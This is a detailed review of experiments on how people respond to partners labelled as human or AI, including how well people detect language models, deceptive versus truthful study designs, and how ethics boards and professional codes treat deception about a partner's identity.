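| Number of participants | Probability they give to "my partner is a program" | Guess "program" for money | Mention a doubt in a free comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 60% | 45 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| **Total: 100** | | **55** | **6** |

High rates of suspicion also predate chatbots. The speech study dates from 2017, and Rahwan and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1970s in which half of the participants given a false account of its purpose said they were suspicious. To show a change over time, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same cover story in different years and recruit people the same way each time. They should also pair some participants with a real person, to find out whether people have become better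 at spotting programs or merely doubt everyone more.

### Telling people from language models

Turing tests indicate how much participants could learn from a partner's behaviour if they looked for clues. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones analysed 616 text conversations in which 111 students took turns as judges. In each, a judge questioned one partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a human or an AI. The judges were right 64% of the time. They recognised 71% of the humans and 60% of the AI partners, some of which ran on ELIZA, a primitive program from the 1960s.

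Judges mistook real people for AIs in 29% of their conversations with humans. Another 50 students, who only read the transcripts, made this mistake 27% of the time. These readers judged one version of the language model GPT-4o to be human in 84% of cases, more often than they judged real people to be human. This version was instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes.

Much larger tests also find that people do only moderately well. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when that partner was a bot.

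Telling human answers from AI answers seems to be getting harder. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave 3,824 participants short stories about situations such as deception or irony. Each story came with a question and two written answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Some participants had to pick out the human answer and others the AI answer. The researchers measured performance using *d*′, which is 0 for pure guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two apart.

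| Task | Answers from GPT-4 | Answers from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

A *d*′ of 0.27 corresponds to getting about 55% to 58% of the pairs right, depending on how the percentage is calculated, compared with 71% to 78% for a *d*′ of 1.10. A simple statistical model could still separate human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length. Most people did not make good use of these features, though frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers.

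These results suggest that participants in a short text conversation will seldom recognize a well-prompted model as an AI. They also mean that an experimenter who truthfully says a partner is human cannot count on that partner seeming human. If participants expect a bot, a real person's replies may do little to change their minds.

The Personal Imitation Game, the deception study in *Who are you?*, shows how often people suspect a machine when, unlike Turing-test judges, they haven't been told to look for one. In each round, a player chatted with two others and had to decide which was a particular friend and which was imitating him. The 20 participants had known the friend, who led the research, for 2 to 13 years. They did not know that a language model given ten years of his messages was playing some of the roles.

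Before revealing that an AI had played, the researchers asked whether any player might have been one, and six of the 20 participants (30%) said they had suspected it. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted some of these suspicions, and they had no comparable figure for a game without an AI. Participants also answered once for the whole session, so the 30% is not a detection rate per conversation.

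None of the six mentioned the speed of the replies. The system usually took about 25 seconds to respond, close to the human median of 26. Players noticed that it overused emojis, repeated itself and began several messages the same way. But they expected one of the players to be a friend doing an imitation, so they could attribute anything that seemed exaggerated to that. A cover story can make a machine's mistakes look human, which may explain why suspicion was not more common. The cover story also makes the result hard to apply to studies whose participants expect a normal conversation.

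### Responding to a label without believing it

The experiment with the identical chatbots Sam and D12 raises the possibility that a label can affect participants even if they don't believe it. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), each participant talked to both chatbots in random order, and both used the same script of questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. Participants wrote more to Sam, the supposed human, and, as Dolan reports, found that conversation more comforting and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. However, they also rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it.

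Most participants suspected that both were chatbots. Laban concludes that the difference came from how the researchers introduced and named the chatbot, not from belief in a human partner. This is plausible, but participants who suspected a chatbot may not have been sure. Suppose participants on average saw a 5% chance that D12 was a person and a 30% chance that Sam was. If certainty that one is talking to a person adds 40 words to an answer, and partial belief adds proportionally fewer, then the difference in belief would add 10 words (0.25 × 40), even though most participants thought Sam was probably a chatbot.

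Any remaining difference would come from the label itself, through the human name or demand characteristics. Each participant met both versions, which made the comparison obvious and may have strengthened those cues. Because the versions differed in both name and description, it is impossible to tell which mattered.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the name by telling everyone that both partners are chatbots but still calling one Sam and the other D12. If people still wrote more to Sam, the name alone would be enough to produce a difference. To test the role of belief, researchers could keep the "human" label and randomly vary how much evidence supports it, for example by having a confederate briefly phone some participants. If the label's effect grew as more people believed it, that would suggest belief is a cause, though the phone call might also make participants friendlier for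 other reasons.

Without such evidence, researchers cannot conclude from a label effect that people behave differently because of what they believe about their partner. Showing that most participants passed a suspicion check is not enough, because the label's wording might also have affected those who believed it. This matters least for practical questions about wording, since a company that wants to know whether customers write more to a chatbot called Sam does not need to know why they do.

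### Whether deception spoils later studies

Economists fear that people who have been deceived in one experiment will distrust the next experimenter. *To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008) tested this with 261 people from the University of California, Berkeley, who played a trust game. In this game, one player sends money to another, the researchers triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. In half of the sessions, participants had human partners. In the other half, 129 people played against a program that the researchers presented as a person, and learned the truth while waiting to be paid.

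Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to a seemingly unrelated study, with an extra $10 for coming. The 142 who returned played three games without deception. They divided $20 between themselves and an anonymous partner, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble became steadily more attractive, so a consistent player would switch to it once and never switch back.

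| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for the second study | 58% | 51% |
| Women who returned | 66% | 43% |
| Men who returned | 48% | 65% |
| Amount kept out of $20 | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 65% | 68% |
| Chose inconsistently between gambles | 2.6% | 13.8% |

Deceived and undeceived players barely differed in how much money they kept or how often they defected. Jamison and colleagues had expected deceived players to keep more and defect more often because they would suspect that they faced another computer. The inconsistent choices may mean that some deceived participants no longer took the research seriously, but only about 11 people in all chose this way. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found clear evidence for only one of the differences in the table, which was that deceived women were less likely to return.

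The experiment was too small to rule out harm. The published figures imply that deception could have had any effect from lowering the defection rate by 13 percentage points to raising it by 18. Assignment was also not fully random, because the first three sessions had to be truthful so that the researchers could use them to program the computer players. The people who resented the deception most may have stayed away. They could not then behave differently in the next study, but their absence would make the participants who did return less representative.

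In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) found that deception did not significantly affect the validity of results, whether participants had experienced it themselves or had only indirect exposure to it. Rahwan and colleagues describe what appears to be the test of direct experience as a replication of the Berkeley experiment, and report that the replication lost only 8% of its participants between phases. This makes its finding of no difference in behaviour more convincing, because few people could have left out of resentment.

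Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch compared people who had experienced deception before with people who had not. According to the Psychonomic Society, they recruited more than 600 participants from psychology, economics and online subject pools, had them play games about sharing money, and asked about suspicion and past deception. They did not deceive anyone, so any suspicion was mistaken. People who had experienced deception before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played much like trusting ones. The analysis favoured no effect of suspicion on behaviour over some effect by more than 30 to 1.

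The researchers did not assign people's histories at random, so anyone who had left a pool because of deception was missing from the comparison. Participants from psychology pools, where deception is common, were also more likely than those from economics pools to say they were suspicious when asked directly. Online participants were the least likely to say so, even though online pools usually allow deception. The type of pool may therefore affect suspicion for reasons other than its rules on deception.

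In two experiments with 927 and 1,209 online workers, Rahwan and colleagues found that people who reported past deception were more suspicious, but they were no more dishonest when they could earn money by misreporting coin tosses or dice rolls. In the second experiment, only 11% reported that no researcher had ever deceived them, so some online pools have few undeceived participants left for economists to protect.

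The coin and dice tasks had no partner, so suspecting that a partner was a machine gave participants no reason to act differently. Sharing games are a better test of whether suspicion changes behavior, but people can divide money fairly out of habit, without thinking much about who receives it. Experiments that compare responses to humans and to AI are more vulnerable because their results depend directly on whether participants accept the "human" label. Harrell and Traeger, for example, found that people who had met a "bot" became more doubtful about the real person they played next.

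All four research groups collected their data before ChatGPT was released in late November 2022. Their evidence that deception has little effect on later behaviour in simple economic games probably still holds, because it does not depend on what machines can do, but it is weaker evidence about conversation. The deceived participants at Berkeley learned that a computer could choose amounts of money, which would not have surprised many of them. A debriefing today may teach people that they confided in a language model for half an hour without noticing, and they could reasonably suspect afterwards that any text partner might be an AI.

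On the other hand, chatbots are now so common that people may suspect one whether or not a researcher has ever deceived them. A new experiment might then find little difference between deceived and undeceived participants because both groups are suspicious. To avoid mistaking this for trust, the researchers would also have to measure how many people in each group believed their partner was human. They could do this by repeating the Berkeley experiment with a conversation in place of the trust game and inviting everyone back to talk to a real person.

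## Experiments that tell participants the truth

Telling participants truthfully who is human and who is AI avoids the risk that they will detect a lie. But people and machines behave differently, so comparing truthfully labelled partners mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the behaviour. Other researchers lie to avoid this problem. There are several ways to separate the two effects without lying, but each has a drawback.

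### Truthful techniques

The simplest technique is to tell participants truthfully whether their partner is a person or an AI, in a task where the partner's behaviour cannot influence them. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had some participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with either another person or an AI agent. Neither player sees the other's choice before choosing, so participants can respond only to what they know about their partner. In the notation used earlier, R(machine, person) equals R(person, person), so the behaviour effect is zero and the honest comparison gives the label effect. Across this game and a trust game, participants in the United States cooperated less with the AI than with a person, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

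This technique can't be used to study what happens once partners respond to each other. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had participants exchange messages with a partner before each of ten rounds of a cooperation game, and told them truthfully whether each partner was a human or a machine. People cooperated about as much with language-model agents that acted fairly as with other people. The label may have had no effect, or the agents' good behaviour may have offset it. Wang and colleagues also ran the game without disclosing whether partners were human, which helps to separate these explanations.

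Researchers who don't tell participants whether their partner is human or AI can keep the instructions identical while changing the partner, or compare a true label with no label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI* (2026) made the second comparison, using a working chatbot that took the user's side in a personal dispute. The study recruited 2,800 people, and its four conditions differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no label, and another read that the chatbot was AI, not human. But participants who are told nothing make their own assumptions. Most people who open an unlabelled chatbot presumably assume it is AI, so this comparison probably measures the effect of a reminder more than a change of belief.

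A researcher can also tell participants the true probability that their partner is human. Participants read that their partner is equally likely to be a human or an AI, and the software then picks one at random. Everyone reads the same true sentence, so any difference in how people respond to the two kinds of partner must come from the partners' behaviour. But a participant who takes the sentence literally is never sure which kind they have. If people respond in proportion to the probability, telling them "a human or an AI" instead of "an AI" has only half the effect of telling them "a human", and the smaller effect is harder to detect.

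Another option is to have the computer replay recorded human choices. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) cites an auction study by Teubner and colleagues in which a computer opponent submitted bids that people had made earlier. The computer then behaves exactly as people did, but it cannot react to the participant, so replay works in a sealed-bid auction, where nobody sees the other bids, but not in a live one.

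Researchers who build a working AI can truthfully tell participants that they are dealing with a machine, and the machine can react to them, but the researchers give up control over its errors. Collins notes that economists usually train a statistical model on existing data, for example to predict students' results. These models tend to outperform people by so much that participants do best by following them, which leaves little collaboration to study. He praises Lai and colleagues for taking the harder approach of building a model that classified online comments and highlighted the words behind each decision.

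### An auction with nine descriptions

Ferraz and Houf combined all of these techniques except replay. Their 1,395 participants, all UK residents, formed 362 human-human pairs and 671 human-AI pairs.

Each pair played 30 rounds of a live auction for a prize of 100 points, raising a shared bid in steps of 5. Both players paid their own final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Someone who has bid 95 against an opponent's 100 therefore loses 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb well past the 100 points the prize is worth.

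Both AI opponents learned from about 104,000 actions by 206 pairs of people. One learned to reproduce typical human play. The other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well, and participants read that it was "an AI trained to play optimally".

The table shows the number of pairs in each condition. A dash marks a combination that would have required a false statement.

| What participants read about the opponent | Faced a human | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
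|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| "a human" | 206 | – | – |
| "AI trained to imitate humans" | – | 52 | – |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | – | – | 55 |
| Human or imitating AI, even chance | 28 | 59 | – |
| Human or optimising AI, even chance | 27 | – | 59 |
| Imitating or optimising AI, even chance | – | 54 | 55 |
| "human or AI", even chance | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| "an AI" | – | 55 | 53 |

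The descriptions overlap, so readers can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the opponent's behaviour even though some cells are empty. Of the people who faced the imitating AI, 52 read that their opponent was that AI, and 59 read that it was either that AI or a human. Both descriptions were true and both groups faced the same program, so comparing them shows the effect of mentioning a human. People who read "human or AI" could face any of the three opponents, so comparing along that row shows the effect of the opponent.

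Ferraz and Houf pooled these comparisons in one equation:

median price = α + effect of the actual opponent + effects of every opponent mentioned

Here α is 56.2 points, the median for people who read only "an opponent" and faced a human. For someone who read "human or AI trained to imitate humans", the equation adds both label effects. Ferraz and Houf used medians because a few pairs bid so high that they would have dominated an average.

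| | Change in median price, as % of the prize | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Read that a human was possible | +6.7 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3) | 0.021 |
| Read that an optimising AI was possible | −8.8 (−15.8 to −1.8) | 0.013 |
| Read that an imitating AI was possible | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Read that "an AI" was possible | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Faced the imitating AI | −9.3 (−17.0 to −1.7) | 0.016 |
| Faced the optimising AI | −9.3 (−15.6 to −3.0) | 0.004 |

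Mentioning a human rather than an optimising machine made a difference of 15.5% of the prize (5.9 to 25.1), although the opponent was the same. This difference is stronger evidence (p = 0.002) than either label's effect alone, because both effects would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after correcting for the four labels tested.

Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of the description matters, not the distinction between human and machine as such. Their evidence that the distinction doesn't matter is weak. The plain "an AI" label had no detectable effect, but its estimate and p-value imply an interval from about −9 to +3, so that label could have lowered prices as much as the optimising label appeared to.

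An exploratory analysis suggests that the labels worked by changing how often players raised their own bid while they were already winning. People who read that their opponent might be human did this about 0.6 times more per round, and people who read about an optimising machine did it about 0.7 times less. Neither description detectably changed how often players answered an opponent's bid.

The opponent's behaviour mattered too. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with an AI. The AIs had little chance to learn the truce needed for both players to profit, because only 28 of the 206 pairs they learned from had managed it. The effect of behaviour therefore applies to these two programs, not to machines in general.

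### What the equation assumes

The equation fills the empty cells by adding the effects of label and behaviour. Nobody read "a human" while facing the imitating AI, but the equation gives that cell a median price of 56.2 + 6.7 − 9.3 = 53.6 points. This is correct only if mentioning a human has the same effect whoever the opponent is, and people who expect a human may compete hardest when the opponent also bids like one. Researchers could partly test this with the even-chance descriptions, which mention a human whether the opponent is a human or an AI. However, two of the cells with a human opponent contain fewer than 30 pairs.

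The equation also gives "a human" and "human or AI" the same human effect, although "human or AI" means an even chance of facing a machine. The figure of 6.7 therefore combines the effect of certainly facing a human with that of possibly facing one, and does not show how much further prices would rise if people were certain they faced a human.

Ferraz and Houf's experiment is also limited because it assigned descriptions to whole online sessions instead of to individuals. The session in which everyone read "a human" ran first, in February 2026, because it supplied the training data for the AIs. The sessions whose descriptions mentioned an optimising machine all ran between 19 and 22 March. People who sign up on different dates may differ, and the published intervals omit this source of error because they were calculated as if each pair were independent. The problem is probably smaller than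 in a laboratory, where everyone in a session shares a room and an experimenter, but assigning individuals at random would have avoided it.

### Participants who doubt the truth

After the last round, participants could earn 15 pence by guessing correctly whether their opponent had been a human or an AI. Of those who had been told, truthfully, that it was a human, 61.4% guessed AI. People who had faced an AI guessed correctly about 90% of the time, but this is partly because participants were generally inclined to guess AI, as 78% of them did.

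Participants may therefore disbelieve a true label, and disbelief can shrink its effect just as it shrinks the effect of a false one. But the 61.4% figure does not measure how many people disbelieved the label while they were bidding. Some may have accepted it at first and changed their minds after watching the opponent bid far past the value of the prize. Others may not have considered whether it was true until they were asked.

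Participants' guesses cannot support Ferraz and Houf's conclusion that the label effects do not require people to believe the opponent is human. As Ferraz and Houf acknowledge, the guess came too late to show belief during play. More than a third of those told "a human" still guessed human at the end, and others may have done so earlier or thought it fairly likely throughout. The label effects showed no clear pattern over the 30 rounds, but the estimates for single rounds are too noisy to rule out that the effects faded as doubts grew. Asking participants for the probability that their opponent is human, before the first round and again during play, would be more informative, though it might make them more suspicious.

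### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) also avoided deception. Of its 3,552 participants, about 2,900 played five economic games, and the rest tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones.

The players learned that one person in each game had support from ChatGPT, which might decide for that person. Both people received the resulting money, so the partner was always a real person with something at stake. In the "transparent" groups, participants without this support made two decisions in each situation, one in case their partner decided and one in case ChatGPT decided for the partner. The researchers paired people afterwards and paid them according to the case that applied. In the "opaque" groups, participants knew that their partner could hand the decision to ChatGPT,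 but made one decision without knowing whether the partner had done so.

The table shows the decisions in the transparent groups. In the stag hunt, players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 10 units of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

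| Decision | If the partner decides | If ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

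Participants got no feedback between games, so these differences come from the label and not from how ChatGPT played. They also show how mistaken people's expectations can be, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. The differences might change once people have experience with an AI partner.

An index that combines all the decisions was lower when participants knew they faced ChatGPT, but not when they were unsure. It averaged 0.69 towards a human partner, 0.65 towards ChatGPT, and 0.71 when participants did not know which would decide. Participants who were unsure handed over 41% of their own decisions to ChatGPT and expected others to do so too. If they had averaged how they would treat a person and ChatGPT, the index would have been about 0.67. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval of −0.005 to 0.04 for the uncertain average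 minus the human average, so a fall from 0.69 to 0.67 is unlikely.

The reason may be that people give a partner of uncertain identity the benefit of the doubt, as Dvorak and colleagues suggest, but it could also be the format of the questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), shows that the 0.69 and 0.65 come from the same people, who answered for both cases, while the 0.71 comes from a separate group who answered once. Asking people for two answers encourages them to make the answers different. Researchers could remove this difference in format by having each participant make one decision, with separate groups for a partner who is a person, ChatGPT or unknown.

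Everyone in the opaque groups had read that ChatGPT might decide, so the experiment also does not show how people behave when they have no idea that an AI may be involved.

### Literally true but misleading

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave the same advice two true labels. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them an estimate of 163 pounds. This was the average of 415 people's guesses in an earlier study, and it was almost exactly right. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of past participants. Others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, because the figure was an average calculated from people's guesses.

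The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds and moves to 153 after seeing advice of 163 gives that advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the "algorithm" an average weight of 0.45 and people 0.30. They also gave the "algorithm" more weight when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one person would find another (0.38 against 0.26).

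Collins doubts that this wording avoids deception. In the attraction task, participants read only that an algorithm had estimated how attractive someone would seem, not that it had averaged 48 people's answers. Reading that, he would have imagined a program that analysed the description of the person.

Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm". The most common answers were a calculation or equation (42%) and a step-by-step procedure (26%). Both definitions cover averaging, so the label was literally true, but participants pictured something more than averaging when they read it.

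The results give the wording some support. If people followed the advice only because they did not know it came from other people, the gap between the labels should have been smaller in the weight task, which mentioned the earlier participants under both labels. The gap there was 0.15, similar to the 0.16 and 0.12 in the other tasks. However, the tasks differ in other ways, and a phrase about running calculations may still suggest something more sophisticated than an average.

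Logg and colleagues later told participants more about where the advice came from, and the "algorithm" again had more influence (0.34 against 0.24). But this time the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on 314 people. A well-informed participant should prefer the algorithm, so the result does not show whether the original wording misled anyone. A better test would tell one group that the algorithm had averaged other people's estimates. If that group gave the advice no more weight than a group told it came from people, the original effect must have depended on not telling participants how the algorithm worked.

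The same question applies to the auction. "An AI trained to play optimally" accurately described how Ferraz and Houf had trained their program, but participants may have expected a very strong opponent. It won 49.9% of its rounds, slightly fewer than the imitating AI. It earned more on average, but in a typical match it lost 85 points, compared with 102 for the imitating AI. The 8.8-point fall in prices may therefore be a response to an exaggerated idea of the AI's skill. The wording still had a real effect, but people might respond differently over 30 rounds against a machine that played as well as the description implied.

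### Comparison with deceptive experiments

If deception distorts label effects, truthful and deceptive versions of the same experiment should give different results. None of the studies described here includes both versions.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used deception to keep behaviour comparable. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal. Every player was human, but the screen presented some as AI. In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18% less. This figure measures a player's earnings in a negotiation, so it cannot be compared with the 6.7% and 8.8% from the auction, which measure the price in a contest.

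The studies also do not show whether the false label was easier to believe than the true one. Only 9.2% of Godazgar and colleagues' participants said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI, while 61.4% of the auction participants who were truthfully told "a human" guessed otherwise. These figures are not comparable because the first comes from reported doubts and the second from paid guesses.

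The closest comparison between honest and deceptive experiments is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dvorak and colleagues' figures of 49% and 56% correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.75, a weaker label effect than the 0.35 and 0.52 that Harrell and Traeger found by presenting a program as a person. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Harrell and Traeger's participants played ten rounds with the same partner and saw its moves, while Dvorak and colleagues' participants chose once, and ChatGPT was earning money for a real person. Zhou and colleagues selected studies for their large meta-analysis by what participants believed about their partner, whether or not the belief was true, so it does not settle whether honesty changes the label effect either.

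A direct test would randomly assign people to truthful and deceptive versions of the same task. In the auction, researchers could add one of the missing conditions by telling some people who face the imitating AI that their opponent is human. If the median price were near 53.6 points, the truthful design would have predicted the result of the lie. Otherwise, either the effects are not additive or the lie changed behaviour in some other way. The researchers would need larger even-chance groups to tell which.

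## What ethics boards and professional rules allow

Researchers who want to lie about who is human usually need approval from an ethics board. The board starts from informed consent, the principle that people should learn what a study involves before they agree to take part. Someone who agrees to talk to another student but gets a language model has not agreed to what happens, so the researchers must ask the board to relax its usual consent requirements. The main rules treat lies about identity like any other deception, so each board must decide how general tests of risk and necessity apply to them.

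### Consent in the United States

The Common Rule, the federal rules on research with people, covers studies that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains two routes for a study that deceives its participants.

One option is for an ethics board to waive or alter consent. The board must find that the study involves no more than minimal risk, that the researchers could not practicably carry it out otherwise, and that the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, the board must also find that the researchers need the data in identifiable form. Researchers must give participants further relevant information afterwards when appropriate.

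Risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. A board cannot use this route for a study that exceeds that limit, however valuable the results would be.

When a board alters consent, it may omit or change many of the usual elements, such as the explanation of the study's purpose, but it must keep the general requirement to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. If a reasonable person would want to know that the stranger asking about their most treasured memory is a program, the rules, read literally, bar the board from approving a consent form that hides this. The board could still waive consent altogether, which requires the same findings as altering it. This is odd, because someone who signs an incomplete form knows more than someone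 who signs nothing. In practice, boards may well read the requirement more loosely.

The other route is an exemption from most of the Common Rule for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. Such an intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and it must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

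The exemption covers deception only if participants agree to take part after learning that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research. They do not have to know what the deception will be.

In recommendations published by HHS (2017), a federal advisory committee explained how it would apply these conditions. It interpreted "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day, so a week of daily conversations with an AI companion would not qualify. Studies that attach sensors to the body would not qualify either, because researchers may collect data only through participants' responses, data entry, observation or recording.

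Two of the committee's examples involve deception. In one, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal and are told that the researchers won't reveal some aspects of the study until the end. Only some of the customers then see a suggested service charge. The committee considered this study exempt. In the other, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects them. These students also know in advance that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee would not exempt the study because it expected many of them to feel shame and humiliation, both when rejected and when they learned the truth.

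Universities can add their own conditions. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) requires that the hidden information be unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part, and it bars researchers from misleading them about anything that could be substantively upsetting. A study that fails such a test loses the exemption but can still be approved after review. If the risk is minimal, one experienced board member may be able to approve it without a full meeting.

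### Psychologists' codes and other countries

The current ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) took effect in January 2017. Under standard 8.07, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. Under standard 8.08, psychologists must also take reasonable steps to correct participants' misconceptions and to minimise any harm they discover they have caused.

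The American Psychological Association is preparing a replacement for its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*. Under the 2024 draft, psychologists who want to deceive participants would still have to show that they cannot achieve the value of the research by other means, but they would no longer have to show separately that this value is significant. The draft has several new standards on artificial intelligence, but its standard on deception does not mention programs that pose as people.

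Sixty-six groups commented on the draft before the consultation closed in March 2025, and the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) expected a second draft and another round of comments. According to the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the task force was due to discuss its current draft at a convention in August 2026.

Rules elsewhere use similar tests with different thresholds. The Canadian rules in the table come from the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the national policy on research with people. The Dutch rules come from a 2018 code for the social and behavioural sciences, as quoted by Erasmus University Rotterdam. In April 2025, Dutch deans of social science accepted a revised version, the National Ethics Council for Social and Behavioural Sciences' *Code of Ethics for Research in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (2025).

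| Rules | Limit on harm | Why deception is needed | Debriefing | Withdrawal of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule (waiver or alteration) | Minimal risk | Study not practicable otherwise | Whenever appropriate | Not among the conditions |
| APA code (2017) | No severe emotional distress or physical pain | Significant value, and no feasible alternative | By the end of data collection | Required |
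| Canada (2022) | Minimal risk | Impossible or impracticable otherwise | Whenever possible, practicable and appropriate | Whenever possible, practicable and appropriate |
| Netherlands (2018) | No procedures that can cause physical or mental harm | Integrity of the research outweighs participants' interests, or public interest | After participation | Not specified in the clause on deception |

The Dutch clause also requires researchers to explain what they withheld in such a way that participants themselves consider their consent still intact. A study could therefore satisfy the board beforehand and fail this requirement afterwards, if many participants said they would never have agreed.

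The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) quotes the British Psychological Society's condition that the research objective must have strong scientific merit. The society also expects the deception to be essential to the results and researchers to have a plan for managing risk and relieving harm. Oxford classes incomplete disclosure as a type of deception. A researcher there who doesn't say whether a chat partner is a person or a program may therefore need the same approval as one who lies, even though many researchers would not call such silence deception.

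### How a board might judge three designs

Most Wizard-of-Oz studies should meet the limit on risk, since asking a supposed machine to book a hotel is no more stressful than daily life. Privacy is a harder problem because people may tell a machine things they would keep from a stranger, or treat it in ways that would embarrass them if a person were present. The people who insulted Vero, the fake AI teammate, learned in the debriefing that a person had heard them. If the topic had been their health or their marriage, the presence of a hidden listener could easily have affected their willingness to take part, which alone would disqualify the study from exemption under UNC Charlotte's conditions.

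Having a hidden person play the machine is easy to justify if no one can yet build the robot under study, but harder if a language model could do the job instead. Canada's research ethics policy requires researchers to use a design with fuller disclosure if it can achieve the study's aims, so they would have to explain to an ethics board what a hidden person can do that a model cannot. Saving a few weeks of programming would not be enough, because the policy defines "impracticable" as undue hardship that jeopardises the research, not mere inconvenience.

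A program that poses as a partner in an economic game is the easiest of the three to defend on risk. The task resembles the regulation's examples of harmless interventions, and few people will be distressed to learn that the player who took their money was a program. The argument that the deception is necessary is weaker. Karpus and colleagues truthfully told people whether they faced a person or an AI in a game with a single move, and Ferraz and Houf separated labels from behaviour over 30 rounds without making a false statement. A board could reasonably ask why the next study of this kind needs a false statement.

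An ethics board could also suggest telling all participants that their partner is equally likely to be a person or a program. The Canadian policy accepts something close to this in clinical trials, where hiding which treatment patients get does not count as altering consent if they know their chance of receiving each one. Participants in the game would likewise know the odds but not which kind of partner they had.

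The researcher's best objection to this design is that it costs more and answers a slightly different question. An even chance could halve the label's effect, and the study would then need about four times as many participants. A study that needed 400 people at £3 each would need 1,600 and cost £3,600 more. For an online experiment, that extra cost seems more an inconvenience than a hardship. But for the brain-imaging study by Mahmoodi and colleagues, which had to scan each participant, quadrupling the numbers could make the research impossible. The rules set no numerical threshold between inconvenience and hardship, so two boards could decide differently on the same proposal.

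When a chatbot poses as a person in an emotional conversation, researchers can often show easily that the deception is necessary, because no truthful instruction can make someone certain that a program is a person. The risk is harder to judge. The conversation itself may be pleasant, but much of the risk lies in the debriefing, when a participant who has confided in a sympathetic stranger learns that the stranger was a chatbot and that the researchers planned the deception.

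The dating-app example is the nearest comparison in the federal guidance, but it is imperfect because its researchers set out to make students feel rejected, while those who study closeness want people to feel understood. But the committee also expected the debriefing to hurt, and someone who has told an invented person about a bereavement might feel just as foolish as someone who has flirted with one. The participants most convinced by the deception may also be the most at risk of being hurt by it. For example, the people who believed that the chatbot Jessie was human were lonelier at the outset than those who knew they were chatting with an AI, though perhaps by chance.

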